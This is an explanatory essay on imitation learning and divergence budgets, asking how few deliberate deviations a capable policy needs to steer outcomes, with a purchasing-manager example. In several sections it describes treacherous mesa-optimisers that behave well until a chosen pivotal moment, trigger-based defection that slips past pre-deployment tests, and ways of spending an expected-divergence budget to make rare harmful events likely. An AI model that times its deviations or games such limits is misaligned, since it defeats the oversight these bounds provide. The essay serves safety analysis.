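# Concentrated deviation: how few divergent choices a capable policy needs to steer outcomes

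## Demonstrators, imitators and the distance between their policies

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to predict what a trusted actor would do and then does it. Part of its appeal for AI safety is that a good copy of a careful person ought to be about as safe as the person. But a copy that matches the person on almost every decision can still be unsafe if the few decisions where it differs determine the outcome. According to the concentrated-deviation argument, a capable system could deliberately deviate on just those decisions, so a small total difference from the trusted actor would not guarantee a small difference in outcomes.

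A purchasing manager at a manufacturing firm makes 10,000 buying decisions over several years. Before each one, she can see a history of every order she has placed and every response, such as quotes, late deliveries and complaints from the factory floor. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any such history. It uses probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent. Given the same history, the manager might choose Supplier A nine times in ten and Supplier B the tenth. She is the *demonstrator*, the trusted policy. A program that learns to predict her choices and then places the orders itself is an *imitator*. The whole sequence of orders and responses is a *trajectory*. Since the manager and her suppliers both behave partly at random, a policy gives a probability for every trajectory that could occur.

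Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study imitators in this very general setting, where a policy may depend on the entire past and the environment never restarts. Earlier theory had assumed environments that restart. They contrast a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. The manager's firm is like the program with one car, because nobody resets it after a ruinous contract, and one early mistake can change the course of all later events. When a decision is hard, their imitator can *query*, which means handing the decision back to the demonstrator instead of acting.

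### Measuring the difference

The usual measure of the gap between two policies is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Suppose that for some order the manager would choose Supplier A with probability 0.9 and Supplier B with probability 0.1, while the imitator has 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence from imitator to manager is

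0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.044 nats.

The divergence is zero for identical policies and never negative. Swapping the two distributions changes it to about 0.037 nats. Cohen and colleagues put the imitator first, which matters for safety. An imitator that never picks Supplier B has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats, while one that always picks B has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If the imitator gives any probability to an action the manager would never take, the divergence is infinite. A finite divergence therefore rules out such actions, but still allows the imitator to omit things the manager might have done. A second measure, *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, it is 0.1.

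By the *chain rule*, the divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories equals the expected sum of the per-decision divergences. This removes the need to list every possible trajectory of 10,000 orders and compare their probabilities, which would be impossible.

KL(trajectories) = E[ KL(decision 1) + KL(decision 2) + … + KL(decision 10,000) ]

The probability of a trajectory is a product, with one factor for each action and one for each response from the world. Both policies face the same suppliers, so the response factors cancel in the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the same trajectory, and taking the logarithm turns the remaining product of action factors into a sum. This cancellation requires suppliers to treat an order the same way whoever placed it. Cohen and colleagues use this step to prove their own bound on divergence. They state the requirement as an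 assumption and call an environment that meets it fair.

The expectation is over the histories that the imitator's own actions produce. If a departure of 2.3 nats occurs only after a history that appears in one run out of a hundred, it adds about 0.023 nats to the total. A policy that departs from the demonstrator only in rare circumstances is therefore close to her by this measure. This is reasonable, since in this example nothing unusual happens in ninety-nine runs out of a hundred.

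It is easy to confuse the total divergence over a run, the average divergence per decision, and the number of decisions at which the policies differ. The table compares three imitators under the simplifying assumption that the manager chooses Supplier B with probability 0.1 at every order.

| Imitator | Decisions that differ | Average divergence (nats) | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
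| Gives B a probability of 0.2 at every order | 10,000 | 0.044 | 444 |
| Gives B a probability of about 0.1065 at every order | 10,000 | 0.00023 | 2.3 |
| Matches the manager at 9,999 orders and always picks B at the remaining one | 1 | 0.00023 | 2.3 |

The imitator with the slight tilt and the imitator with the single departure have the same total and the same average. The first of them sends Supplier B about 65 more orders than the manager would, scattered over several years. The other sends B at most one more. Whether that one order matters depends on whether it is for printer paper or for ten years of the firm's steel, and neither the total, nor the average, nor the count of differing decisions depends on that at all. (A decision counts as differing when the probabilities differ. The manager had a one-in-ten chance of choosing B at that order herself, so the order book might show nothing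 odd.)

A *divergence budget* caps the total divergence over a run. A limit on the average is much weaker, and it weakens further as the run gets longer. The main term in the bound that Cohen and colleagues prove grows with the number of steps raised to the power two-thirds. If the run grows from 10,000 decisions to a million, that term's average per decision falls to about a fifth of its old value, but the total it allows grows more than twentyfold. Guarantees about error rates have the same weakness. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, an essay of May 2021, points out that a guarantee of very infrequent errors still allows one at a very important time.

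### Models with objectives of their own

Ordinary learning errors have no particular tendency to occur at the steel contract. For deviation to concentrate there, something has to choose when to deviate, and the candidate that prompted this discussion is the mesa-optimiser.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is a search through settings of its parameters, so the training procedure is an optimiser. If the trained network also runs a search, for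 instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best, it is a mesa-optimiser.

The programmers choose the objective that guides training, but not the one that guides the network's own search, which is whatever objective went along with good scores. The paper's example is a program that learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in those mazes, so in a maze with blue doors and red clutter, the program may competently head for the clutter. Closing the gap between the training objective and the learned one is the *inner alignment problem*. A mesa-optimiser is the network itself, running a particular kind of algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

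A Bayesian imitator of a purchasing manager begins with a large collection of candidate models of her and gives each a prior weight. Each model outputs probabilities for her next order. After each order, the imitator raises the weight of the models that had given it a high probability and lowers the weight of the others. Cohen and colleagues suggest one collection that consists of all programs that compute a policy in linear time, with prior weights that halve for every additional bit of program length. A collection that rich will include programs that plan towards some goal of their own, and some of those will predict the manager very well, because accurate prediction keeps their weight up.

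*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives a reason to doubt that such programs are too long to matter. A goal-directed model needs a goal and planning machinery on top of what an honest model needs to predict, but the difference in length may be small. The manager is a planner with goals, so any good model of her must already describe goals and planning, and the extra code that redirects this machinery might be short. Ten extra bits would cut the prior weight by a factor of about a thousand. After that, no amount of evidence would change the ratio between the two models as long as they predict the same orders. This does not establish that goal-directed models would carry most of the weight, but the essay's complaint is that nobody has an argument that excludes them.

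A *treacherous model* predicts the demonstrator correctly until a chosen moment, then predicts falsely to serve its own objective. False predictions matter because the imitator acts on them. If the model in charge assigns a 99% probability to the manager signing the steel contract with a certain supplier, the imitator will almost certainly sign it, whatever she would have done. Protection against this would be an *influence bound*, a proved upper limit on how far a policy, or a model inside it, can change the probability of events. For example, a bound might use the manager's own chance of bankrupting her firm to set an upper limit on the chance of bankruptcy when the imitator does the buying.

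### The announcement of 2021 and Hubinger's objection

The question arose in this form on 18 February 2021, when Michael Cohen announced the work with Hutter and Nanda in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2021). Their imitator queries the demonstrator for help when its plausible models give different predictions, and Cohen wrote that this made it possible to "bound the extent to which mesa-optimizers could accomplish anything".

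In the first of the post's 123 comments, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which a great many bad models each err on a different decision. The discussion then turned to when such models would make their errors. Cohen said he had been assuming that every treacherous model errs once. If a model's false prediction leads to a query, the model loses its standing as soon as the demonstrator's actual choice contradicts the prediction, so it can control little besides when it errs. Cohen noted that some moments matter more than others. Christiano also asked how much training data would reduce the divergence between whole trajectories to any chosen small value. Cohen replied that his bound does not approach zero with any amount of data.

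Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisers, made a more basic objection. He wrote that Cohen had assumed away the entire inner alignment problem by treating the imitator as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. A real imitator would be a trained neural network, and in his view the whole difficulty is that nobody can guarantee what kind of reasoner training will produce.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, pointed out that Hubinger had mistaken the role of Bayesian updating. In Cohen's construction, it plays the role of the training process. It selects among models of the demonstrator, which may themselves be optimisers, and it could select a bad one. Shah's example was a model that simulates an alien civilisation whose members realise they are in a simulation, predict well so that the updating favours them, and later turn treacherous. Shah argued that an algorithm that blocks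 this with some probability does address inner alignment, though he agreed with Hubinger that it mostly leaves aside what makes the problem risky in practice. Hubinger accepted the correction and marked his comment as no longer endorsed.

Hubinger still held that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, differs from perfect Bayesian updating. Gradient descent adjusts one network step by step. At best, he suggested, it resembles choosing the single most probable model, whereas Cohen's imitator needs several top models so that one can contradict another. Vanessa Kosoy, who had used a similar method in her own work, thought the difference was smaller. She argued that the inner alignment problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it there is progress, and that repeated training from random starting points might supply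 the several models. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If they share a flaw, they will agree in the very cases where the imitator should ask the demonstrator for help.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen agreed that an ensemble of neural networks may have correlated errors, and he limited his claim to idealised Bayesian reasoning. This narrows where the influence bound applies but doesn't change the arithmetic of divergence, because the chain rule holds for any two policies, however they were produced. A neural network that imitates the manager can diverge from her by 2.3 nats on one steel contract, just as a Bayesian imitator can, but it has no list of rival models whose disagreement would send the contract back to her.

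## The argument that a few divergent choices are enough

The core of the argument appears in two comments on michaelcohen's 2021 post. Vanessa Kosoy imagined an evolutionary search for a program that predicts a sequence. The search finds a highly intelligent mind with its own aims. The search would discard it for predicting badly, so it predicts accurately until it "produces a malign false prediction at a critical moment". In a separate exchange with Cohen, Paul Christiano wrote that "any competent model will err very rarely", with fewer than one error on average over the number of steps that training can cover. If training covers 10,000 orders, a model with an error rate below one in 10,000 will often complete them all without an error.

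Christiano made his remark while disputing Cohen's expectation that many treacherous models would err at similar times. Kosoy wanted to show that such a mind must know its prediction is false, so an equally powerful search could find a program that uses the same knowledge to abstain. Hubinger doubted this because he thought the mind might be little more than a general routine for thinking up good strategies, with no separate piece that anyone could copy into a safer program. The argument needs five assumptions, which neither Kosoy nor Christiano listed.

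### The five premises

1. A bound on total divergence limits how much a policy departs from the demonstrator, but not when. By the chain rule, many small departures can add up to the same total as a single large one.

2. Decisions differ greatly in how much they affect outcomes. For at least one outcome that people care about, there are a few *pivotal decisions*, where changing the action greatly changes the outcome's probability. Most decisions can be trivial, and most outcomes can have no pivotal decisions at all.

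3. A capable policy can tell which decisions matter before acting, and which action favours the outcome it is after. It doesn't have to foresee everything or find every pivotal decision. It only has to find some of them much more reliably than a random guess would.

4. Departing at those decisions is affordable. The demonstrator must give the alternative action enough probability for the departure to fit within the budget. One affordable pivotal decision is enough, even if all the others are out of reach.

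5. The effect lasts after the policy returns to normal behaviour. Returning to normal means doing what the demonstrator would do given the new history, and a careful person often preserves what has already happened. She honours a contract even if she would not have signed it herself.

If all five hold, a small budget for total divergence still permits large effects that the policy has chosen. It doesn't follow that any particular trained system will behave this way, since the system would also need an objective that the divergence serves.

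### Two contracts among 10,000 orders

Suppose two of the purchasing manager's 10,000 decisions are pivotal. One is the ten-year steel contract. Two mills have made equally good offers, and she would choose each with probability 0.5. The other pivotal decision is a contract to maintain the factory's furnaces. One of the bidders, Firm Z, has a poor safety record, and she would choose it one time in a million. The remaining 9,998 decisions are orders for things like gloves and printer paper.

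One imitator matches the manager on every decision except the steel contract, which it always awards to the first mill. Another matches her on every decision except the furnace contract, which it always awards to Firm Z. Each differs from her on one decision in 10,000, so a count of differing decisions can't distinguish them. A harmless imitator would have the same count if it always ordered white paper on one occasion when she would have chosen white or cream with equal probability.

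The manager herself would have awarded the steel to the first mill in half of all runs, so an auditor who read the order book would find nothing to question. Awarding the furnaces to Firm Z should astonish anyone who knew her. KL divergence reflects this difference, at about 0.7 nats for the steel and about 14 for the furnaces. It doesn't reflect the difference in importance between the steel and paper choices, since always choosing white paper on that one occasion also adds 0.7 nats.

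### What fails without each premise

Removing premise 1 would require a separate limit on the divergence at every decision. A total of 2.3 nats spread evenly over 10,000 orders allows 0.00023 nats per order. Under that limit, the imitator could raise the first mill's chance of getting the steel contract from 50% to only about 51%, and it could not add unused divergence from the paper orders. But such a limit is hard to guarantee for a system that is still learning, because a single badly learned order would break it.

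Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* describes a world in which premise 2 is false. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the average behaviour over long periods matters. To make this precise, he uses ρ for an upper limit on how much actions at one step can differ in expected utility, assuming that the system acts as intended at every later step. The number of steps before developers can retrain the system on what has just happened is k. The goal is then to lose no more than roughly ρk√T over T steps, compared with a system that always acts as intended.

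Suppose that developers retrain the imitator after every order, no single order is worth more than a ten-thousandth of the firm, and the constant in Christiano's formula is 1. Over 10,000 orders, the loss is at most about 1% of the firm's value. If the steel contract alone is worth half the firm, the same formula gives fifty times the firm's value, which is no limit at all. When no decision is pivotal, good average behaviour is enough, and a policy gains little by saving its budget for one moment. (Because Christiano assumes proper behaviour afterwards, ρ limits the damage from one departure followed by a return to normal. A low ρ can therefore mean that premise 5 is false instead, because the world repairs each departure.)

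Without premise 3, departures would occur at random. A policy that picked one of the 10,000 orders at random would have a 0.02% chance of picking one of the two contracts. Large effects would still be possible, but only by chance, so the word "chosen" would have to be removed from the conclusion.

Christiano had used a version of this premise in earlier work on the *universal prior*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. He argued that intelligent beings simulated inside some of those programs might try to influence the predictions. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes him on their first step, controlling the parts of the prior "being used to make important decisions". The essay also points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program could not, strictly speaking,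 use it or simulate anyone who does. It is therefore unclear how they would search for the places where someone is relying on it. This difficulty doesn't arise for the imitator of Cohen and colleagues when its models are all linear-time programs, because that imitator is computable. A model of the purchasing manager also has an easier task, since it receives the same order history she does, including the invitation to tender for ten years of steel.

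Premise 4 fails if the manager would never take the action that matters. Had she ruled out Firm Z completely, no finite budget would have let her choose it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports an experiment in which the result depended on the size of the budget. The agent was a language model trained with rewards (reinforcement learning). For each episode of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had a fixed budget of divergence from Mixtral, the language model it started from. With 20 nats, the agent could use enough of the budget at the start to switch to saying nothing, a simple policy that was initially unlikely under Mixtral. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget on the same switch but could not ensure that its replies would be empty.

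The agent's budget, though, measured its distance from a language model rather than from a person. According to the paper, a simple policy that behaves nothing like a human can still diverge quite little from a model that predicts humans. A departure may therefore fit within the budget when distance is measured from an imitator, even if it would far exceed the budget when measured from the person being imitated.

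The silence in the experiment also illustrates premise 5. The agent had to diverge from the base model only near the start, presumably because a model that has just seen several empty replies will predict another one. From then on, staying silent was normal behaviour by the base model's standard. Similarly, the manager would keep ordering steel from whichever mill held the contract.

If the effects of each departure were undone, the policy would have to keep departing and incur a penalty each time. For example, if the firm could cancel the steel contract after a month, one departure would secure the first mill only a month of orders. But in many situations the effects can't be undone. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients and can't restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

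They also review a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that shows how much depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Suppose an imitator errs at a rate of ε in the situations that the demonstrator's actions lead to. When the imitator acts on its own for T steps, the upper limit on its errors is T²ε, because one early mistake can take it into situations it never learned to handle. Where recovery is approximately possible, Ross and Bagnell found a training method that lowers the limit to Tε. Over 10,000 orders, the second limit is 10,000 times lower.

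### Slight tilts, accidents and gambles

A policy can also cause great harm without any pivotal decision, by leaning slightly in the same direction thousands of times. Christiano acknowledges this in *Low stakes alignment*, where he imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in small steps over thousands of days. People could still lose control of that world "in a thousand tiny pieces" if they could not understand what the AI was doing at each step. In the 2021 discussion, he also noted that when the imitated human behaves partly at random, treachery can take the form of "small stochastic shifts" in the predicted probabilities.

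A toy example by Cohen and colleagues contains both routes to the same loss. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each with fixed preferences about how often a restaurant should have certain features, such as a Michelin star. A client quits once some other set of preferences explains the recommendations so far more than 100 times as well as the client's own. A client who wants a star on two nights in three will put up with an occasional odd choice, and quits only when a skewed pattern has built up. A client who always wants a star quits after a single miss. The skewed pattern leaves statistical evidence that grows with every recommendation, whereas the single miss gives no warning. (An agent who correctly understood the second client would never leave out the star, so that miss has infinite divergence from her policy. It satisfies premise 5 and fails premise 4.)

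An accidental error at a bad moment is harder to tell apart from concentrated deviation, because the action can be identical. An imitator that has seen very few large tenders might favour the first mill because it learned badly. The two differ in how they respond to testing. Kosoy suggested in the 2021 discussion that developers could run a system in many synthetic environments before deployment, each for as long as they intended to use the system. With n such environments, the probability of a failure in deployment would fall to roughly 1/n, so a thousand simulated careers as a purchasing manager would bring it to about one in a thousand.

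Hubinger agreed that this might work against failures that occur at random, but not against a model that fails only under a particular condition. His example was RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. A model could behave well until the factors appeared in its input, and developers who didn't know the factors could not include them in a test. The trigger might also be the date, or signs that the model's overseers had become less powerful. Kosoy replied that her synthetic environments would come from the same distribution as the real one, so the model could not tell them apart. Hubinger thought it was probably impossible to keep any competitive system from working out whether it was still in training. If he is right, a clean test record limits how often random failures will happen but provides very little evidence about errors that the model avoids during testing and makes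 later.

A high-leverage choice may also have results that nobody can predict. Suppose the manager has to choose between two warehouse sites, and her choice will eventually determine who runs the firm in twenty years, through a long chain of chance meetings and hires. Beforehand, each candidate's chances look the same for either site, so a policy aiming for a particular successor would have no reason to prefer one site over the other. It could use its whole budget on this choice and change the future enormously without steering it. Concentrated deviation therefore requires knowing which option serves the aim, as well as which choices have large effects. With the steel contract, this is easy if the aim is for the first mill to supply the steel, since awarding it the contract does that. If the aim is to bankrupt the firm within ten years, the policy would have to know which of two equally good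 offers will turn out badly.

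## How much a divergence budget can change the probability of an outcome

Foresight helps a policy choose where to depart from the demonstrator, but making an outcome certain still requires a minimum total divergence. That minimum depends only on how likely the outcome was when the purchasing manager did the buying. It is the same whether the policy departs once, at the ideal moment, or spreads its departures over a thousand orders.

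### The minimum cost of changing a probability

Take any event that either happens or doesn't happen during a run, such as Firm Z getting the furnace contract. Let p be its probability when the manager decides and q its probability when the imitator decides. Now sort all possible trajectories into two piles, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. The chain rule applies to this sorting as well:

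KL(trajectories) = KL(piles) + E[ KL(trajectories within the pile) ]

The last term is never negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for the piles, which involves only two probabilities:

KL(trajectories) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*, which states that summarising data never increases the divergence between two distributions. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove another instance in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. They show that comparing two policies by how often each takes each action in each situation, averaged over a run, never gives a larger divergence than comparing their whole trajectories.

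If the imitator makes the event certain, q is 1 and the minimum divergence is ln(1/p). The manager would give the steel contract to the first mill half the time, so the minimum for that contract is 0.69 nats. For the one-in-a-million furnace contract, it is 13.8 nats. A single forced choice uses exactly this much divergence, and the inequality shows that no plan can use less. The table gives the highest probability that an event can reach on various budgets.

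| Probability with the manager | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 26% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |

An imitator can reach these figures when its own choices determine whether the event happens. If the event also depends on suppliers or the weather, the figures are upper bounds that the imitator may not be able to reach.

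Ten nats are enough to force about 14 even choices like the steel contract, since each takes 0.69 nats. The manager would have produced that particular set of 14 results about once in 16,000 runs. The same ten nats are not quite enough to guarantee Firm Z a single contract. Still, the divergence needed to force an event grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Forcing an event with a probability of one in a trillion takes 27.6 nats, just twice as many as the furnace contract, although the event is a million times rarer.

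*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* applies this reasoning in reverse. The agent that learned to keep silent was playing a teacher in conversation with a student, and in some runs its budget was 10 nats, which corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. According to the paper, probably fewer than one in 22,000 conversations written by people would have a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged by more than 10 nats from the people whose writing had trained the model. This follows only if nearly all of the agent's conversations showed the pattern. If half did, the minimum would be about 4.3 nats.

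The inequality limits how much effect a given divergence can have, but a large divergence can have little effect. The imitator that gave Supplier B a probability of 0.2 at every order used 444 nats on routine purchases. If it had diverged only on those purchases, the probabilities for the steel and furnace contracts would not have changed, and all of that divergence would belong to the last term in the equation above, the differences within each pile. The only advantage of concentrating the budget on the right decisions is that it avoids this waste.

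### When waiting is cheaper than forcing

Concentrating divergence in a few choices doesn't always minimize the total, even for a policy with a precise goal. Suppose the firm holds 20 small tenders during the run, and the manager gives each to a certain dealer with probability 0.05. The imitator is trying to ensure that the dealer wins at least one. With the manager in charge, this would happen in about 64% of runs, so making it certain requires a divergence of at least ln(1/0.64), or about 0.44 nats.

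An imitator that forces the result at the first tender uses ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, of divergence, almost seven times the minimum. One that behaves normally for 19 tenders and forces the last only if the dealer has won nothing uses 3.0 nats in 38% of runs, or 1.1 nats on average. The policy that diverges least starts the dealer's chance at 7.8% and raises it after every loss, to 51% at the nineteenth tender and 100% at the twentieth if the dealer still has nothing. It diverges so little because it makes the same choices, in the same proportions, as the manager does in those of her runs where the dealer happens to win something.

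A single decisive departure therefore uses less divergence than other strategies when only one route leads to the outcome. If the demonstrator often reaches the outcome by herself, along many routes, a policy can save divergence by relying mostly on the chance that her usual choices will lead there.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* notes that a policy keeps any divergence budget it has not used. An imitator that has matched the manager for 9,999 orders can use its entire budget on the last one.

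### Gambling with an expected budget

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can exceed its budget in some runs if it stays below it in others. With a budget of one nat, an imitator can give Firm Z a 9.5% chance of winning the furnace contract, but it cannot make that outcome certain. In the runs where it picks Firm Z, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the manager's is about 11.5. In the other runs, the logarithm is about −0.1, because the imitator is slightly less likely than the manager to choose an ordinary firm. The average of these two values, weighted by how often they occur, is one nat.

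A chance of one in a million has become almost one in ten. A budget meant to prevent a rare disaster would have to account for increases this large. Keeping the furnace contract's probability below 1% requires a budget of at most 0.08 nats for the whole run, which would still allow the steel contract's probability to rise from 50% to about 70%.

The budget also applies to each copy separately. If ten firms each installed an imitator with a budget of one nat, and all ten imitators gambled on Firm Z, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the ten firms signed with Firm Z. A regulator concerned with the whole industry would have to sum the ten budgets.

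A stricter rule would cap the log-ratio in every run instead of its average. With a cap of c, the imitator could not make any trajectory more than eᶜ times as probable as the manager would. A cap of one nat would let Firm Z's chance rise only from one in a million to 2.7 in a million. The program in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* partly implemented such a rule. After each token, it deducted the log-ratio of the token the agent chose from the remaining budget. But it limited only the average log-ratio for the next token, so an unlikely token could have a log-ratio larger than the remaining budget.

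### Which policy supplies the average

All of these limits use a divergence averaged over what the imitator does. Ordinary imitation training minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the demonstrator to the imitator. Ke and colleagues show this for behaviour cloning, the simplest method, in which a program learns from recordings to predict the demonstrator's next action. The recordings contain only situations that the demonstrator got into, but the divergence used in the limits also depends on situations that the imitator reaches by itself. Developers can estimate a lower bound on that divergence by comparing recordings of the demonstrator with runs of the imitator, or they can ask an expert what she would do in the imitator's situations.

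The direction of the divergence matters a great deal when an action is forbidden. Suppose the manager has ruled out Firm Z, and the imitator gives it a 50% chance. The divergence is infinite when averaged under the imitator. It is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats, when averaged under the manager, because that average only penalizes the imitator for giving too little probability to the firms she would have chosen. The divergence averaged under the manager rises to 2.3 nats if the imitator gives Firm Z a 90% chance, and to 4.6 nats at 99%.

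Once the imitator has signed a contract with Firm Z, nothing it does later adds to the divergence in this direction. The divergence is averaged over the manager's histories, and she never signs with Firm Z. The imitator could spend the next 5,000 orders emptying the firm's bank account without increasing the total. But if it always awarded the steel to the first mill, the divergence would be infinite, because the manager sometimes picks the second.

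Ke and colleagues illustrate the problem with demonstrators who steer around a tree, half to the left and half to the right. The learned policy can only draw steering angles from a single bell curve of fixed width. In the direction used for training, the divergence heavily penalizes leaving out either side, so the best available policy covers both sides and the middle, where the tree is. They note that there is "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples". With the divergence reversed, the policy steers to only one side, which is safe even though it omits half of what the demonstrators did.

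The training direction does give some protection if the total divergence is very small. An imitator whose divergence in this direction is b nats over the whole run can give a forbidden event a probability of at most 1 − e⁻ᵇ, which is about 1% when b is 0.01. But over 10,000 orders, that allows an average of only a millionth of a nat per order, and a training method would have to achieve this on the rare, large contracts as well as on the printer paper.

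*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows in its first formal result that a policy and a demonstrator can both be very close to the same imitator while the divergence from the policy to the demonstrator is infinite. For instance, an imitator might give Firm Z a 0.5% chance because it hasn't seen enough tenders to learn that the manager would never choose that firm. The divergence from the manager to this imitator is only 0.005 nats. If a second program pursues its own goal and may diverge from the imitator by up to one nat, it can raise Firm Z's chance to about 30%. With 5.3 nats, it can make Firm Z certain to win the contract. The ceiling in the inequality still holds, but p is now the imitator's probability, so the manager's probability of zero no longer constrains the outcome.

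### Total variation

Total variation distance is the same in both directions, and a budget of ε is easy to interpret because no event's probability can change by more than ε. If ε is 0.01, the first mill's chance of getting the steel can rise from 50% to at most 51%, and Firm Z's chance can rise to barely more than 1%. Both limits hold no matter when the policy makes its divergent choices.

Unlike a KL budget measured under the imitator, though, this limit applies equally to all events, including those the demonstrator would never cause. If the manager has ruled out Firm Z, the policy can still sign with it in 1% of runs. Theorem 2 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that an optimiser has reason to use this freedom. A policy that maximises an objective while staying within a given total variation distance of a base policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal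 for that objective.

The proof supposes that the policy has raised the probability of some action that is less than optimal. There must then be a trajectory starting with that action to which the policy gives more probability than the base policy does. Take a tiny amount of probability away from it and give it to a trajectory in which every action is optimal. The first change reduces the distance by that amount, and the second increases it by no more than the same amount. The policy now scores higher and is no further from the base, so the original policy could not have been the best one available. (The paper's formula for the distance, as printed, gives twice the usual value. This changes the size of the budget but not the argument.)

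The result holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. If Firm Z offers the highest recorded savings, all the probability that the optimiser moves at the furnace decision goes to Firm Z, although the manager would never sign with it. The paper concludes that total variation is a much worse safeguard than KL divergence when the optimal behaviour is dangerous. The theorem describes which actions gain probability, but the total probability they gain is still at most ε. With a very small ε, the policy would be fairly safe but would also gain very little from its optimisation.

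A limit on the average distance per decision guarantees much less. Ke and colleagues show that the total variation distance over a whole trajectory is at most the number of decisions multiplied by the average distance per decision, measured in the situations the imitator reaches. With 10,000 orders and an average of 0.0001, this gives a limit of 1, which excludes nothing. An imitator has exactly this average if it matches the manager at 9,999 orders and does something she would never do at the remaining one.

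### Quantilisers

The stricter rule that caps the log-ratio in every run corresponds to a proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. A *quantiliser* starts with a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples at random from the top fraction f. When f is 1, it copies the base distribution. As f approaches 0, it gets closer to always picking the best action the base distribution allows.

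*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule for how a quantiliser reassigns probabilities. Suppose the manager would choose among four suppliers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and the program's objective ranks them in reverse order, with D best. A quantiliser with f equal to 0.2 starts with the best supplier and divides each probability by 0.2 until the new probabilities reach 100%. D gets 10%, C gets 40%, B gets the remaining 50%, and A gets nothing. No supplier gets more than 1/f times its original probability, in this case five times.

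Any harm that the operators left out of the objective therefore grows by at most the same factor. According to MIRI, the expected harm from using a quantiliser is at most 10 times that from using the base distribution when f is 0.1, and at most 100 times when f is 0.01. Taylor also proved that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

Suppose the quantiliser chooses one plan for all 10,000 orders, with f equal to 0.01. Its divergence from the manager is at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats. An arbitrary policy with an expected budget of 4.6 nats could give Firm Z a 38% chance of getting the furnace contract. The quantiliser can give it at most a 0.01% chance, because it can multiply the original one-in-a-million chance by no more than 100. Both policies have the same limit on expected divergence, but the arbitrary policy can exceed 4.6 nats in some runs if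 it stays far enough below that in others, while the quantiliser can't exceed it in any run.

Ranking plans for several years of purchasing would be very hard, so a developer might want to quantilise each decision separately, but the guarantee would no longer hold for the whole sequence. Suppose a ruinous outcome requires three particular choices, and the manager would make each independently with probability 0.01. The manager would then make all three with probability one in a million. If the objective ranks the ruinous option first each time, a quantiliser with f equal to 0.01 will choose it each time, and the outcome becomes certain. Each decision multiplies the probability by 100, so the three together multiply it by a million. The KL divergence is 4.6 nats per decision and 13.8 nats in total, which is the minimum needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

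MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the overall factor at 100 across 10,000 orders, a quantiliser could discard only about the worst 0.05% of the manager's possible choices, measured by probability, at each order. That would leave it almost no room to improve on her at the decisions where improvement matters.

The guarantee also depends on the kind of mistake in the objective. Carey divides a system's true performance into an explicit reward, which the system can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. If the implicit reward is never positive and the demonstrator's average implicit reward is at least −k, the quantiliser's performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/f. When k is 1 and f is 0.01, performance can therefore be up to 100 lower than the average explicit reward.

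If the implicit reward can be positive, large hidden gains might offset larger hidden losses in the demonstrator's average, so the losses go unnoticed. With hidden gains of up to 1, the possible reduction nearly doubles, to 199. With no limit on hidden gains or losses, the quantiliser has no guarantee, and Carey shows that only copying the demonstrator has one.

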